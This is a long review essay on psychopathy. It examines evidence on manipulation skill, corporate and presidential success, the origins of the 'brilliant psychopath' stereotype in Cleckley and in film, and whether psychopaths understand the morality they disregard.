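The high scorer has twice as many successes in total but half the success rate. If people hear mainly about the successes, the high scorer will look like the better manipulator. The high scorer may even gain more if failure has minor consequences. Low scorers may also attempt only the easiest manipulations, which would raise their success rate without making them more skilled.

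### What would settle it

A decisive test would remove differences in willingness to deceive. Researchers could give everyone the same goal, such as persuading a stranger to accept a false story or hand over part of a payment, and tell them that deception is allowed and expected. They would pay participants by results so that those who care little about the task would still try. Some low scorers, who normally avoid deception, might still feel too guilty to do it well. Asking participants about guilt afterwards would help to identify them.

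A study of manipulation skill should measure what the targets do or believe, since manipulators are poor judges of their own success. Each participant would need to face many targets, because one gullible target can make anyone look skilled. Participants should also tell some true stories, because a person who seems honest is likely to be believed whether or not they are lying. Comparing how often targets believe the true and false stories would separate this general credibility from skill at deception, which is the ability to make a lie as convincing as the truth. Both are useful to a manipulator.

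Researchers would also have to measure willingness and confidence separately, and give everyone an intelligence test. If Machiavellians did better only because they were more talkative or more confident, those traits would explain the advantage. Some targets should meet the same person again weeks later, after learning about the deception, to show whether early success lasts.

The study would need about 190 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20 between Machiavellianism and success, and nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting a correlation of .10. Only 21 people played the ten-dollar game.

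## Whether psychopathic people succeed at work

The popular claim that psychopathic people rise to the top of companies implies that they are overrepresented among managers, get promoted more easily and perform well, and that high intelligence explains their success. Psychopathic people seem slightly more likely than others to hold leadership positions, but they tend to do their jobs somewhat worse. Hardly any evidence exists on the role of intelligence, because researchers who study psychopathy at work seldom measure it.

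### A study of 203 corporate professionals

Much of the evidence that companies contain more psychopaths than expected comes from one study, *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). It covered 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management development programmes, which companies offer to people they consider worth investing in. Of the 203, 158 were already in management, including 21 chief executives, presidents or division presidents.

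Paul Babiak worked as a consultant to all seven companies and rated every participant on the PCL-R himself. He used notes from meetings with them, watched them at work, and talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He left out the items on revoked parole and criminal versatility, which did not apply, and scaled the total from the other 18 items to the usual 40 points.

Four fifths of the participants scored between 0 and 3, but eight, or 3.9 percent, scored 30 or more, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. Because so few people reached the cut-off, the 95 percent interval for that percentage is wide, from about 2 to 8 percent. Babiak and colleagues also converted the scores to those of a shorter checklist to compare the professionals with a community sample. On this scale, 5.9 percent of the professionals and 1.2 percent of the community sample reached a threshold for possible psychopathy,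 although the professionals' average score was slightly lower.

The comparison assumes that Babiak was about as strict as the raters of the community sample. Nobody can check this, because no second rater scored the professionals. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) consider the results preliminary for this reason, and because Babiak knew other things about the participants that could have influenced his ratings.

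The study also provides no evidence that psychopathic people had risen further than others. Psychopathy correlated with rank at only .02, and it was unrelated to whether the company considered someone a "high potential" candidate. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, four (44 percent) were directors or vice-presidents, while 56 percent of the whole sample were directors or above. *The Psychologist* nevertheless says that high scorers in this study tended to hold higher positions. *Leaders without ethics in global business* (Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin, 2010) did report more psychopathy at senior levels, in a survey of 346 white-collar workers.

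### Good presentations, poor teamwork

For most participants, Babiak and colleagues also had performance appraisals by the person's boss and ratings by five to ten other people, whom the participant had usually chosen. The table shows how these correlated with psychopathy.

| What was rated | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity and innovation | .27 |
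| Leadership skills | .04 |
| Performance appraisal | −.41 |
| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |

Psychopathic professionals impressed people with their ideas and presentations but were bad at managing and working with others. Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy is related more to style than to substance. They also suggest that psychopathic people manipulate decision makers, since poor appraisals did not seem to keep them from senior positions or from being considered promising.

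The correlation of −.71 is remarkably strong for two judgements as imprecise as a PCL-R rating and a three-point score for teamwork. One reason may be that both depended partly on colleagues' opinions. Babiak rated psychopathy separately from the companies' assessments, but he had interviewed people who worked with the participants. If colleagues described someone as smooth and selfish, Babiak would probably have scored that person higher on charm and callousness. The same colleagues might also have given the person high marks for presentations and low marks for teamwork.

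Selection bias could explain why poor appraisals were not associated with lower rank. A psychopathic employee with poor appraisals and no charm would probably never have entered a management development programme. The study would then include only psychopathic employees whose charm had made up for their poor performance, even if most others had failed.

### Where "one in five" comes from

The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath goes back to a September 2016 press release from the Australian Psychological Society, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*. It describes research by the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks with Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. In one study of 261 supply chain management professionals, 21 percent had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits. The press release gives a range of 3 to 21 percent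 for the upper levels of business as a whole, and the one-in-five claim uses the top of that range.

Newspapers soon reported on the supply chain professionals as if they were chief executives. City A.M., for example, ran the headline *One in five chief executives are psychopaths, study says*, although the article itself correctly mentions 261 corporate professionals.

In June 2017, a journal retracted a review article by Brooks and Fritzon suggesting that as many as one in five corporate executives showed the hallmarks of psychopathy. According to Retraction Watch (2018), another university had complained that some sentences resembled a passage in a student's thesis. Fritzon, who had examined the thesis, said she had paraphrased the passage by mistake, believing it came from Brooks's draft.

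The retraction therefore concerned borrowed text rather than false data, so it is no reason to reject the 21 percent. Better reasons to reject it are that the study covered only one profession and that any such percentage depends on the cut-off researchers choose. Babiak's 3.9 percent, by comparison, uses the same threshold as research on prisoners. Croom has since put the figure at 12 percent for senior corporate leaders, according to a Big Think article that also repeats the one-in-five figure for chief executives.

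*Problem personalities in the workplace*, a chapter on a corporate personality test, says that very little research has tested whether psychopathic traits are an advantage in business, although the idea is popular.

### Who becomes a leader

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 samples to test whether psychopathic people are more likely to become leaders and whether they lead well. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with effectiveness as a leader. They had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop. This last result is unsurprising, because a leader who doesn't care about other people is unlikely to be interested in their development.

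Even a weak correlation could noticeably increase the share of psychopaths among top leaders, though not to one in five. Suppose that psychopathy and success at becoming a leader both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the most psychopathic 1 percent of people would make up 1 percent of the most successful 1 percent. With a correlation of .10, they would make up 1.9 percent, and they would reach 21 percent only if the correlation were above .6. Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

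The result also depends on what counts as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention* points out that, in the meta-analysis, psychopathy correlated positively with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with their colleagues' ratings of them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may therefore be better at getting appointed than at getting people to follow them.

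The results differed by sex. Among men, psychopathic tendencies had weak positive correlations with both becoming a leader and being effective. Among women, they were largely unrelated to becoming a leader and negatively related to effectiveness. Harms considers this a double standard, in which people tolerate behaviour from men that they punish in women. This is plausible because effectiveness was mostly rated by bosses, colleagues and subordinates, who could be biased. But the difference could also arise because men and women with psychopathic tendencies behave differently or work in different jobs.

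Some of the effectiveness scores were leaders' ratings of themselves, which are even less trustworthy. A separate meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective, but their bosses, colleagues and subordinates did not rate them that way. Narcissistic people were also more likely to become leaders, which may be because they are more extraverted.

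Landay and colleagues also found small curved relationships. On the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for a leader. Too much makes leaders reckless and nasty, while those with too little may lack the boldness to make difficult decisions. If this is right, the benefit comes from boldness, and a bold leader who was neither reckless nor nasty should do better still.

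### Choosing a career

Psychopathic people could be overrepresented in some jobs without being promoted into them, if they are more likely to choose those careers. *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions* (De Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2026) examines how job interests and careers relate to the dark factor, the disposition that all dark traits share, in more than 8,000 people in Germany, the United States and Denmark. Scientific Frontline summarises the study in *Dark personality levels relate to people’s job interests and chosen careers* (2026).

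People with high scores were less interested in social jobs, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, and were less likely to have one. They were also less interested in artistic jobs, though the difference was smaller. They were more interested in "enterprising" jobs, such as management and sales, only in Germany. Danish records of people's actual jobs showed a small, unexpected link between high scores and practical and craft work, but the researchers warn against overinterpreting it.

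If callous people avoid caring professions, they must be somewhat more common in other jobs. A company could then have more psychopathic employees than a hospital even if the company didn't reward psychopathy. The study gives little support to the idea that people with dark personalities are generally drawn to leadership, since they showed this interest in only one of the three countries.

### Job performance and misconduct

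*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2012) examined job performance and counterproductive work behaviour, which includes sabotage, bullying and deliberate neglect of duties. It predates the review on intelligence and covers 245 samples with 43,907 people. The table gives the correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement.

| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour |
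|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.10 | .07 |
| Machiavellianism | −.07 | .25 |
| Narcissism | −.03 | .43 |

None of the dark traits was associated with better job performance. Together they accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in performance and 28 percent in counterproductive behaviour. O'Boyle and colleagues note that general mental ability predicts performance considerably better than these traits do.

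The link between psychopathy and misconduct is surprisingly weak, perhaps partly because of who was studied. Of the 146 samples with data on performance or misconduct, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. The link was weaker in jobs with authority, such as policing. Many of the studies measured psychopathy with a scale from an old clinical questionnaire, and workers' scores on it varied less than scores in the group used to set its norms.

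*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025), a newer meta-analysis of 166 samples with 49,350 people, found that psychopathy went with substantially worse task performance, less voluntary help for colleagues and the organisation, and more counterproductive behaviour. Roth and Klehe contrast this with the weak effects in the 2012 review. According to *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026), the pooled results were published between 2008 and 2024, so newer questionnaires may account for some of the difference.

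Most of the harm was associated with secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive, hostile and emotionally unstable. Primary psychopathy, which is cold, fearless and dominant, had weaker effects. Callous people who control themselves may therefore do less badly at work than impulsive ones, but they are still at a disadvantage. The effects varied with age, time in the organisation and level in the hierarchy.

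Nearly all this evidence comes from studies that measured people only once. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of the dark triad in organisations, found very few longitudinal studies. To find out whether psychopathy helps people get ahead, researchers would have to measure it early in a person's career and then follow that person's pay and rank for years. Without such studies, a link between psychopathy and seniority could equally mean that power makes people more callous.

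### Bold presidents

The best argument that some psychopathic traits help people succeed is about boldness, the mix of social confidence and fearlessness described earlier. Lilienfeld and colleagues tested whether bolder American presidents performed better, using the 42 men who held the office through George W. Bush.

Lilienfeld and colleagues used data from 121 biographers and other experts, who had filled in a personality questionnaire about one or more presidents as they were in the five years before taking office. A formula converted the answers into estimates of boldness, impulsive antisociality and the two factors of the PCL-R. The researchers compared these estimates with surveys in which historians had rated the presidents' performance.

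Bolder presidents received better ratings for overall performance, persuading the public, handling crises and working with Congress. In a survey of 62 historians, boldness explained 3.6 percent of the variation in overall performance and 6.4 percent in public persuasiveness, which correspond to correlations of about .19 and .25. Eight of these historians had also rated the presidents' personalities, but excluding those eight hardly changed the results.

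The other psychopathic traits were mostly unrelated to performance. Impulsive antisociality was associated with more impeachment attempts and more tolerance of unethical behaviour by subordinates. Among the survey ratings, coldheartedness, the closest measure to callousness, was related only to weaker pursuit of equal justice and less ability to compromise.

Compared with the general population, the presidents scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on boldness and 0.74 higher on Factor 1, which includes callousness and manipulation. The difference on Factor 1 might mean that callousness helps people win the presidency, even if it doesn't help them govern. It might also arise because the questionnaire's norms came from a version designed for relatives, friends and acquaintances, who may rate people more kindly than biographers do.

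The main weakness of the study is that the experts knew how each presidency had turned out. Lilienfeld and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using ratings of the years before office, but a biographer who knows that a president handled a war well may still rate him as bolder in those earlier years. The experts also agreed more about boldness (.56) than about Factor 1 (.31), so the study was less able to detect an effect of callousness. Results from 42 presidents also may not apply to middle managers.

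Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern among ordinary people. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, they surveyed 3,388 people online and found that psychopathic traits, especially boldness, were moderately associated with holding leadership and management positions and with high-risk jobs. However, confident people may be more likely to describe their job as a leadership position.

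### Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

Those who count boldness as part of psychopathy can cite Cleckley's original descriptions, which included charming people with successful careers. The psychologist David Lykken called heroes and psychopaths "twigs from the same branch", because fearlessness can lead to either heroism or crime. On this view, psychopathy develops from a bold temperament and a separate tendency to lose control, and the boldness explains why psychopaths seem confident and untroubled while other impulsive criminals are often anxious.

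The main objection to treating boldness as part of a personality disorder is that it is not harmful and is only weakly related to the harmful traits. Among the presidents, boldness correlated at only .09 with impulsive antisociality and .16 with Factor 1. In a study of 96 prisoners that Lilienfeld and colleagues cite, bolder men reported more heroic acts, such as breaking up fights and helping stranded motorists. Bolder people also tend to have less anxiety and depression.

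Babiak and colleagues define psychopathy more strictly, as a combination of interpersonal, emotional, lifestyle and antisocial features, all present at high levels over a long time. By this definition, a president who was bold but considerate and law-abiding would not be psychopathic.

The dispute is partly about words. Its answer determines whether "psychopathic traits" can be said to help leaders, but it does not affect the more interesting question of whether ruthlessness helps. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that bold, callous people do better than equally bold but kind people. Neither the presidential study nor the meta-analyses show this.

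### Self-control in young offenders

Self-control may also explain why some psychopathic people do better than others. In *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, Lasko and Chester (2021) tested the idea that the successful ones develop enough conscientiousness to restrain their antisocial impulses. (They call this a compensatory model, but it is unrelated to the "compensatory" hypothesis about intelligence.) They analyzed seven years of data on the 1,354 serious juvenile offenders described earlier, whom other researchers had used to study IQ and crime.

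PsyPost reports that the more successful psychopathic offenders developed impulse control faster than their less psychopathic peers but never quite caught up with them. This fits an earlier survey described by the educational publisher Pearson, in which professionals who had known a successful psychopath said that person was more responsible and less impulsive than criminal psychopaths.

In the main analysis, "success" meant not reoffending, which is very different from succeeding at work. The result is also not very surprising, since we would expect people with better impulse control to commit fewer crimes. But it fits the research on job performance, where the impulsive side of psychopathy accounted for most of the harm. In both work and crime, psychopathic people seem to do better when they have less of the impulsivity typical of psychopathy.

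### Whether intelligence explains success

Babiak and colleagues suggest that the interpersonal facet is linked to "the ability and intelligence to manipulate and con others", but they did not give their participants an intelligence test. They base the suggestion partly on three earlier studies of patients and offenders, all of which Neumann co-wrote, and partly on their finding that participants high on this facet got better ratings from their own colleagues for communication, creativity and strategic thinking. Such ratings are not a test of intelligence, however, and psychopathy was unrelated to education (.07).

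The presidential study controlled for estimates of the presidents' intelligence. These came from judges who had rated the presidents on adjectives such as "intelligent", "wise" and "insightful". For presidents since Ronald Reagan, the estimates were extrapolated from ratings of openness to experience. Most of the links between boldness and performance remained, so bold presidents did not seem to do better just because they were more intelligent. But this is a weak test, because ratings of wisdom may also depend on how well a presidency went.

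The correlations in earlier sections suggest that intelligence could not explain a general tendency for psychopathic people to succeed at work. Psychopathy correlates with intelligence at −.075, so even if intelligence correlated with success at work at .50, this link alone would give psychopathy a tiny negative correlation with success, about −.04.

Intelligence could still determine which psychopathic people succeed, as the moderated-expression model predicts. A direct test would need to measure psychopathy, intelligence and career progress in the same people, starting before employers selected any of them. It would also need to follow those who lost their jobs, because a study of current managers would miss most of the people who failed.

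## Where the idea of the brilliant psychopath comes from and why it lasts

The idea that psychopaths are brilliant comes mainly from an influential psychiatric book of 1941 and from fiction, which had clever villains long before the diagnosis existed. Neither source could show how intelligent psychopathic people usually are. In one survey, about a third of students counted high intelligence as a sign of psychopathy. Several explanations for why the belief lasts are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

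### What Cleckley meant by "good intelligence"

The earliest psychiatric descriptions implied only that these patients could reason normally. In *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, Bate, Boduszek and colleagues (2014) trace this view to Philippe Pinel, a founder of modern psychiatry, who thought antisocial behaviour could occur alongside an intact intellect. In 1835, J. C. Prichard described people who could talk and reason about any subject but could not behave decently.

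Hervey Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) lists 16 typical features of psychopathy, starting with "superficial charm and good 'intelligence'". He also wrote that the psychopath is "usually more clever than the average person", whether one judges by tests or by conversation.

Watts and colleagues explain that Cleckley put "intelligence" in quotation marks because psychopaths often behave foolishly. His list also includes poor judgement and failure to learn from experience or follow any life plan. Cleckley's typical psychopath is therefore almost the opposite of a criminal mastermind, because they talk well and do well on tests but keep ruining their own life.

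*Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopedia entry that follows Cleckley closely, describes a woman in her early twenties who had shown high intelligence in tests, in her studies and at work. She once left home with a few dollars and a vague idea of marrying a soldier, who told her on the phone to go back. She would do well in a job, then stop turning up. After several such failures, she still gave employers her psychiatrist's name as a reference for her reliability and good character.

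### Why the case histories could not settle the question

According to the online textbook publisher Noba, Cleckley's book focused on patients committed to hospital. Such a group is likely to exclude psychopathic people who go to prison instead or whose families never seek treatment for them. Watts and colleagues report two more specific objections. Robert Hare and Craig Neumann argue that Cleckley's patients were mostly educated people of average or high social class. Johansson and Kerr suggest that Cleckley may have written up only the most striking patients, who may also have been the most intelligent.

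The diagnosis also favoured intelligent people. Psychiatrists at the time reserved it for patients without "mental deficiency". If that meant excluding everyone with an IQ below 70, this alone would raise the average IQ of the remaining group by about 0.8 points. Because Cleckley counted intelligence as a sign of psychopathy, a dull patient would have fitted the description less well than a bright one who behaved the same way.

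Crego and Widiger collected systematic ratings of Cleckley's 15 detailed cases for *Cleckley's psychopaths*. The raters judged all but one of the 15 to be of above-average or superior intelligence, as Watts and colleagues report. If half of all psychopathic people were above average, a random group of 15 would include at least 14 such people only about once in 2,000 tries. The meta-analyses found that psychopathic people are not more intelligent than others, so Cleckley's cases cannot have been typical. (The raters also depended on Cleckley's own descriptions, so they could not have corrected any exaggeration.)

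Case histories can show that intelligent psychopaths exist, but not how common they are. To find out how intelligence is distributed among psychopathic people, researchers have to define psychopathy without reference to intelligence, test everyone in a group who meets the definition, and compare them with people who don't.

### Hare and Babiak

Hare based the Psychopathy Checklist partly on Cleckley's work but left out his criterion of good intelligence. In a 2008 review, Hare and Neumann concluded that there was little reason to think psychopathic people were especially intelligent.

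A narrower version of the idea survived, in which intelligence goes with the charming and manipulative side of psychopathy. Babiak and Hare wrote a popular book about psychopaths in companies, *Snakes in Suits* (2006), and their later study of corporate professionals suggested this link without testing it. A reader could easily get the impression that psychopaths in general are clever, though Hare had rejected that claim.

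### From Moriarty to Hannibal Lecter

Heilskov's *The Great American Disorder* (2026) traces the psychopath's place in the public imagination to Cleckley's criteria. This is plausible for the word and the clinical details, but writers had invented brilliant villains long before Cleckley. In 1893, Arthur Conan Doyle introduced Professor Moriarty, a gifted mathematician who secretly organises much of London's crime.

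In *Psychopathy and the Cinema*, Leistedt and Linkowski (2014) examined one villain from each of 400 films released between 1915 and 2010. They discarded 274 villains as too unrealistic, such as those who were invincible, had magical powers or were not human. That left 105 men and 21 women. Forensic psychiatrists and film critics diagnosed these characters by watching the films and discussing how the characters behaved. Science News' *The most (and least) realistic movie psychopaths ever* reports that the project took three years and that Leistedt watched all 400 films himself.

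Leistedt and Linkowski's screening left 126 of 400 film psychopaths, or 32 percent, but it removed only the most far-fetched characters, so those who remained aren't necessarily realistic. The researchers say realistic psychopaths are in the minority but give no number. For 11 of the 126, they list psychosis as an alternative or additional diagnosis. One of these is Norman Bates in *Psycho*, whom they elsewhere describe as psychotic rather than psychopathic. They also don't report how often the judges agreed, so another panel might have reached quite different diagnoses.

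Leistedt and Linkowski describe a typical "Hollywood psychopath", common before 2000, who is highly intelligent, fond of music or fine art, stylish, successful, always in control and implausibly good at killing. Real psychopaths generally lack these traits, especially in combination. The extreme version is the "elite psychopath", such as Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs* (though he is not among the 126 characters). This type became popular after the arrests of serial killers such as Ted Bundy. Film-makers combined these killers' respectable appearance with features of older fictional villains.

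The characters they consider realistic are less glamorous. One is Anton Chigurh, the cold and ruthless killer in *No Country for Old Men*. Another is the main character of *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer*, who leads a chaotic life and cannot plan ahead. But they did not rate the characters' intelligence, so the study cannot show what share of film psychopaths are brilliant.

Films may also make psychopaths seem capable by leaving out some features of psychopathy. *Behind the mask* (Kuss, 2024) cites a study by Davis and colleagues (2020) in which most psychopathic film characters were cold and manipulative but lacked the impulsive and antisocial features, and very few would have met the PCL-R's threshold. The missing features are those most reliably associated with lower intelligence. A film psychopath can therefore seem more competent than a real one even if the writer didn't intend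 to create a genius.

### What people believe

Kuss gave 188 students at a Canadian university a list of 36 characteristics, half of them real features of psychopathy, and asked which ones were signs of it. The students then picked the five most typical. The table shows some of the results.

| Characteristic | Real feature? | Chose it as a sign | Put it in their top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks empathy | Yes | 88.3% | 59.6% |
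| Manipulative | Yes | 78.7% | 43.6% |
| Impulsive | Yes | 70.7% | 28.7% |
| Unusual behaviour | No | 54.8% | 14.4% |
| Delusions | No | 44.7% | 9.6% |
| High intelligence | No | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| No realistic long-term goals | Yes | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| Irresponsible | Yes | 29.8% | 5.3% |

More students associated psychopathy with high intelligence than with irresponsibility or a lack of realistic goals, both of which are on the PCL-R. An even more common mistake was choosing delusions, which suggests that the popular image of a psychopath is partly a brilliant schemer and partly someone who has lost touch with reality.

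The sample was small, so the 95 percent interval for the share of students who chose high intelligence is wide, from about 28 to 42 percent. About two thirds of the students had also taken a university course that covered psychopathy, which is unusual, and the belief may be more common among people who have never studied the subject. Students who had taken a course recognised more real features than the others did, but chose only slightly fewer false ones (4.2 compared with 4.8), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

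Kuss reports that Furnham and colleagues (2009) also found that people often think of psychopaths as very intelligent or high achieving. In that survey, only 39 percent of people could identify psychopathy from a description of a case, compared with 97 percent for depression.

In *Bold, smart, dangerous and evil*, Edens, Clark and colleagues (2013) asked 285 Americans attending jury duty to read about a capital murder trial and rate the defendant. People who considered the defendant more psychopathic tended to consider him more intelligent, bolder, more dangerous and more evil. This shows that people associate psychopathy with intelligence, but not which impression came first.

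### Whether films and television shape the belief

Many people learn about psychopathy from entertainment. For *Psychopathic Personality Misunderstood by Potential Jury Members*, Smith, Edens and colleagues surveyed over 400 people at jury duty. According to Kuss, 75 percent of them named films and television as main sources of their knowledge. The students Kuss surveyed relied more on teaching materials, but 62 percent had also learned about psychopathy from popular fiction.

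The most direct evidence on whether fiction affects how people see psychopaths comes from Keesler and DeMatteo's *How Media Exposure Relates to Laypersons' Understanding of Psychopathy*, which distinguished psychopathic villains from psychopathic heroes, such as the title character of the television series *Dexter*. People who had seen more of the heroes were more likely to credit psychopaths with flattering traits that are not part of the diagnosis. This fits the idea that fiction teaches people to admire psychopaths, but people who already find psychopaths fascinating may also choose to watch more of these programmes.

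An experiment would separate the two explanations. Ostapchuk's *Lay Theories and Attitudes About Psychopathy* (2018) came close by randomly assigning 259 people to watch a short video about either psychopathy myths or dog-training myths. Those who saw the psychopathy video ended up with fewer misconceptions, so even brief exposure can change what people believe. However, a video that corrects mistakes is very different from a thriller, and the result concerns misconceptions about psychopathy in general rather than those about intelligence.

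### Memorable and selected cases

People may judge how intelligent psychopaths are from the examples they remember. Kuss describes a telephone survey in Seattle by Helfgott (1997), who asked people to think of a typical psychopath. Of those surveyed, 78 percent named real killers, including Ted Bundy (28 percent), Jeffrey Dahmer (21 percent) and Charles Manson (12 percent). Bundy, who had studied law and acted as his own lawyer in court, fits the stereotype well. But the survey shows only which examples people remember, and any effect on their beliefs about intelligence is conjecture. Researchers could test it by reminding some people of Bundy and others of a less articulate killer, then asking both groups to estimate the average psychopath's IQ.

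A few famous examples are enough to keep the stereotype alive, and many people fit it. The earlier estimate of 320 people per million who are very high in both psychopathy and intelligence implies nearly 100,000 in a country of 300 million.

Intelligent offenders probably also get disproportionate attention, because an elaborate fraud or a dramatic trial makes a better book than a bungled robbery. By the earlier estimate, about 1.6 percent of highly psychopathic people have an IQ above 130. If writers were 20 times as likely to write about someone in this group as about other highly psychopathic people, the group would make up about a quarter of the psychopaths in books. The figure of 20 is invented, and for crime books and trials this explanation too is conjecture. Cleckley's cases are the best evidence that such selection happens.

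### Whether people assume that manipulators are clever

Manipulating others often takes little more than a willingness to break promises, but it seems natural to infer that anyone who does it must be clever. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023) tested this explanation in *Dangerously Intelligent*. They wrote 12 short profiles of people who were high or low in either primary or secondary psychopathy. They asked 458 participants how likely each person described was to have a high IQ and to have attended university, and combined the two answers into a score from 0 to 10.

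| Type of psychopathy in the profile | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Primary (callous) | 5.53 | 6.20 |
| Secondary (impulsive) | 3.09 | 6.68 |

Participants thought the callous characters were slightly less intelligent than their kinder counterparts, and the impulsive ones much less. If people generally assumed that exploitative behaviour took intelligence, the callous characters should have been rated more intelligent than the kind ones. The test isn't perfect, because university attendance may reflect social class as much as intelligence, and most participants were female students.

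This result seems to conflict with the jury study, in which people who saw more psychopathy in a defendant also saw more intelligence. The results possibly differ because the jurors were judging an accused murderer, while the participants in the newer study were judging the sort of people they might meet. People may associate intelligence with psychopathic killers but not with callous or reckless behaviour in general. We would expect this if the belief came from crime stories, but neither study tested that explanation.

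### Charm and inflated self-estimates

Psychopathic people may seem more intelligent than they are because they are charming and confident at a first meeting. Silverio and colleagues cite research on people in general showing that dominant people seem competent even when they are not, and that people who are good at managing impressions seem more intelligent. However, they also cite a study that looked at psychopathy directly, in which participants in face-to-face interactions rated highly psychopathic people as neither particularly high nor particularly low in intelligence.

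People can also judge a stranger's intelligence to some extent from a short video or even a photograph. This limits how far charm can mislead them, though it may still fool someone who badly wants to believe what they hear.

Narcissistic people may spread the idea by overrating their own intelligence. Gabriel, Critelli and Ee (1994) found that narcissistic students overestimated how intelligent they were, and Paulhus and Williams later found the same. Zajenkowski and Dufner (2020) argue that intelligence is especially important to how narcissists see themselves. Grandiosity is also a feature of psychopathy, so some psychopathic people probably overrate their intelligence too.

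Researchers have tested the inflated self-estimates, but it is conjecture that other people believe them and conclude that dark personalities are clever. Psychopathic people may at least convince one another. In the experiment with the 12 profiles, more callous participants rated the callous characters as more intelligent (*r* = .26).

### The opposite mistake

In 2017, while a draft of the meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues was circulating, some headlines went to the other extreme and presented psychopaths as unintelligent. The researchers had found a negative correlation, but in the final version it amounted to only about one IQ point per standard deviation of psychopathy.

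A correlation of this size means that about 44 percent of people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would still have an above-average IQ, compared with 50 percent of the general population. Fewer than 2 percent would be brilliant, if that means an IQ above 130.

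## Whether psychopathic people understand the morality they disregard

Most psychopathic people seem to know which acts other people consider wrong, and to differ from others mainly in how much they care. The experiments that support this are mostly small, and a few suggest that psychopathic people also understand some moral matters less well, particularly why it is bad to frighten someone. But the research does not support the old idea that they have no understanding of morality.

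If callous people of ordinary intelligence don't understand why hurting others is wrong, their callousness is partly a cognitive problem, and a better understanding might make them kinder. If they do understand and hurt others anyway, then people can understand morality without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) would allow.

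### The psychopath as a test case in philosophy

Moral rationalists believe that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so anyone who understands a moral reason and thinks rationally will be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Zarpentine, a critic of the view, discusses the philosopher Michael Smith's version. It combines a conceptual claim, that a moral requirement is by definition a requirement of reason, with a substantive claim, that such requirements exist. Smith also proposes a "practicality requirement", under which someone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

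A counterexample would be a rational amoralist, someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong, has no motivation to avoid it, and reasons well. Psychopathic people are the obvious candidates, but they have to meet all three conditions. A con man who makes moral claims he doesn't believe does not count, and neither does a man too reckless to act on any of his judgements.

Rationalism has two kinds of opponent. Sentimentalists think that moral judgement rests on emotions such as empathy and guilt, so they expect people without these emotions to judge badly. Others think that people can judge correctly without feeling anything or being motivated to act on the judgement, so they expect psychopathic people to judge normally but behave badly.

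The philosopher Shaun Nichols made two arguments against rationalism in 2002. He asked people about an imaginary psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most thought the psychopath did understand this, which suggests that the ordinary concept of moral judgement does not include motivation. Nichols also argued that real psychopaths do badly on a test of moral judgement although their reasoning seems intact. Autistic children, who often find it hard to take another person's perspective, pass the same test. Nichols therefore attributed the psychopaths' failure to a lack of emotion rather than a lack of reason.

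One of these arguments relies on an imaginary psychopath who understands morality, and the other on real psychopaths, who supposedly do not. If real psychopaths do understand it, the argument from the test fails, but the imaginary case becomes more realistic.

In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) replied that rationalism is compatible with the evidence cited against it. In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argued that psychopathic people reason defectively about what to do, so rationalists can explain their immorality as well as sentimentalists can. Some evidence supports the existence of such a defect. Psychopathic people tend to miss information outside the focus of their attention, keep pursuing a goal despite punishment, and have trouble unlearning a choice that is no longer rewarded. Robert Hare describes a psychopath who had forgotten his wallet and bludgeoned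 a shopkeeper to avoid paying for beer he was taking to a party. Someone so focused on the beer may not think about the shopkeeper's welfare, or even about prison.

This explanation works better for impulsive crimes than for calculated ones. A person who cheats a business partner for years has to keep a lot in mind, including what the partner wants and would object to. Briefly losing sight of a moral reason is also different from not understanding it. Zavaliy (2012) argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If being irrational means choosing bad ways to get what one wants, some callous people are rational. If it means wanting the wrong things, calling them irrational only repeats that they are immoral.

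Low general intelligence cannot explain psychopaths' disregard for morality. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, describes them as typically scoring average or better on intelligence tests. This slightly overstates their scores, but the deficit found in meta-analyses is far too small to explain their conduct.

Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists would do better to reply that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons, which would make a psychopath's lack of feeling a failure of reason. This may save rationalism, but only by including in "reason" something that intelligence tests don't measure. A person could have an IQ of 130 and still lack it, so Coates's view is compatible with the idea that intelligence and values can vary independently.

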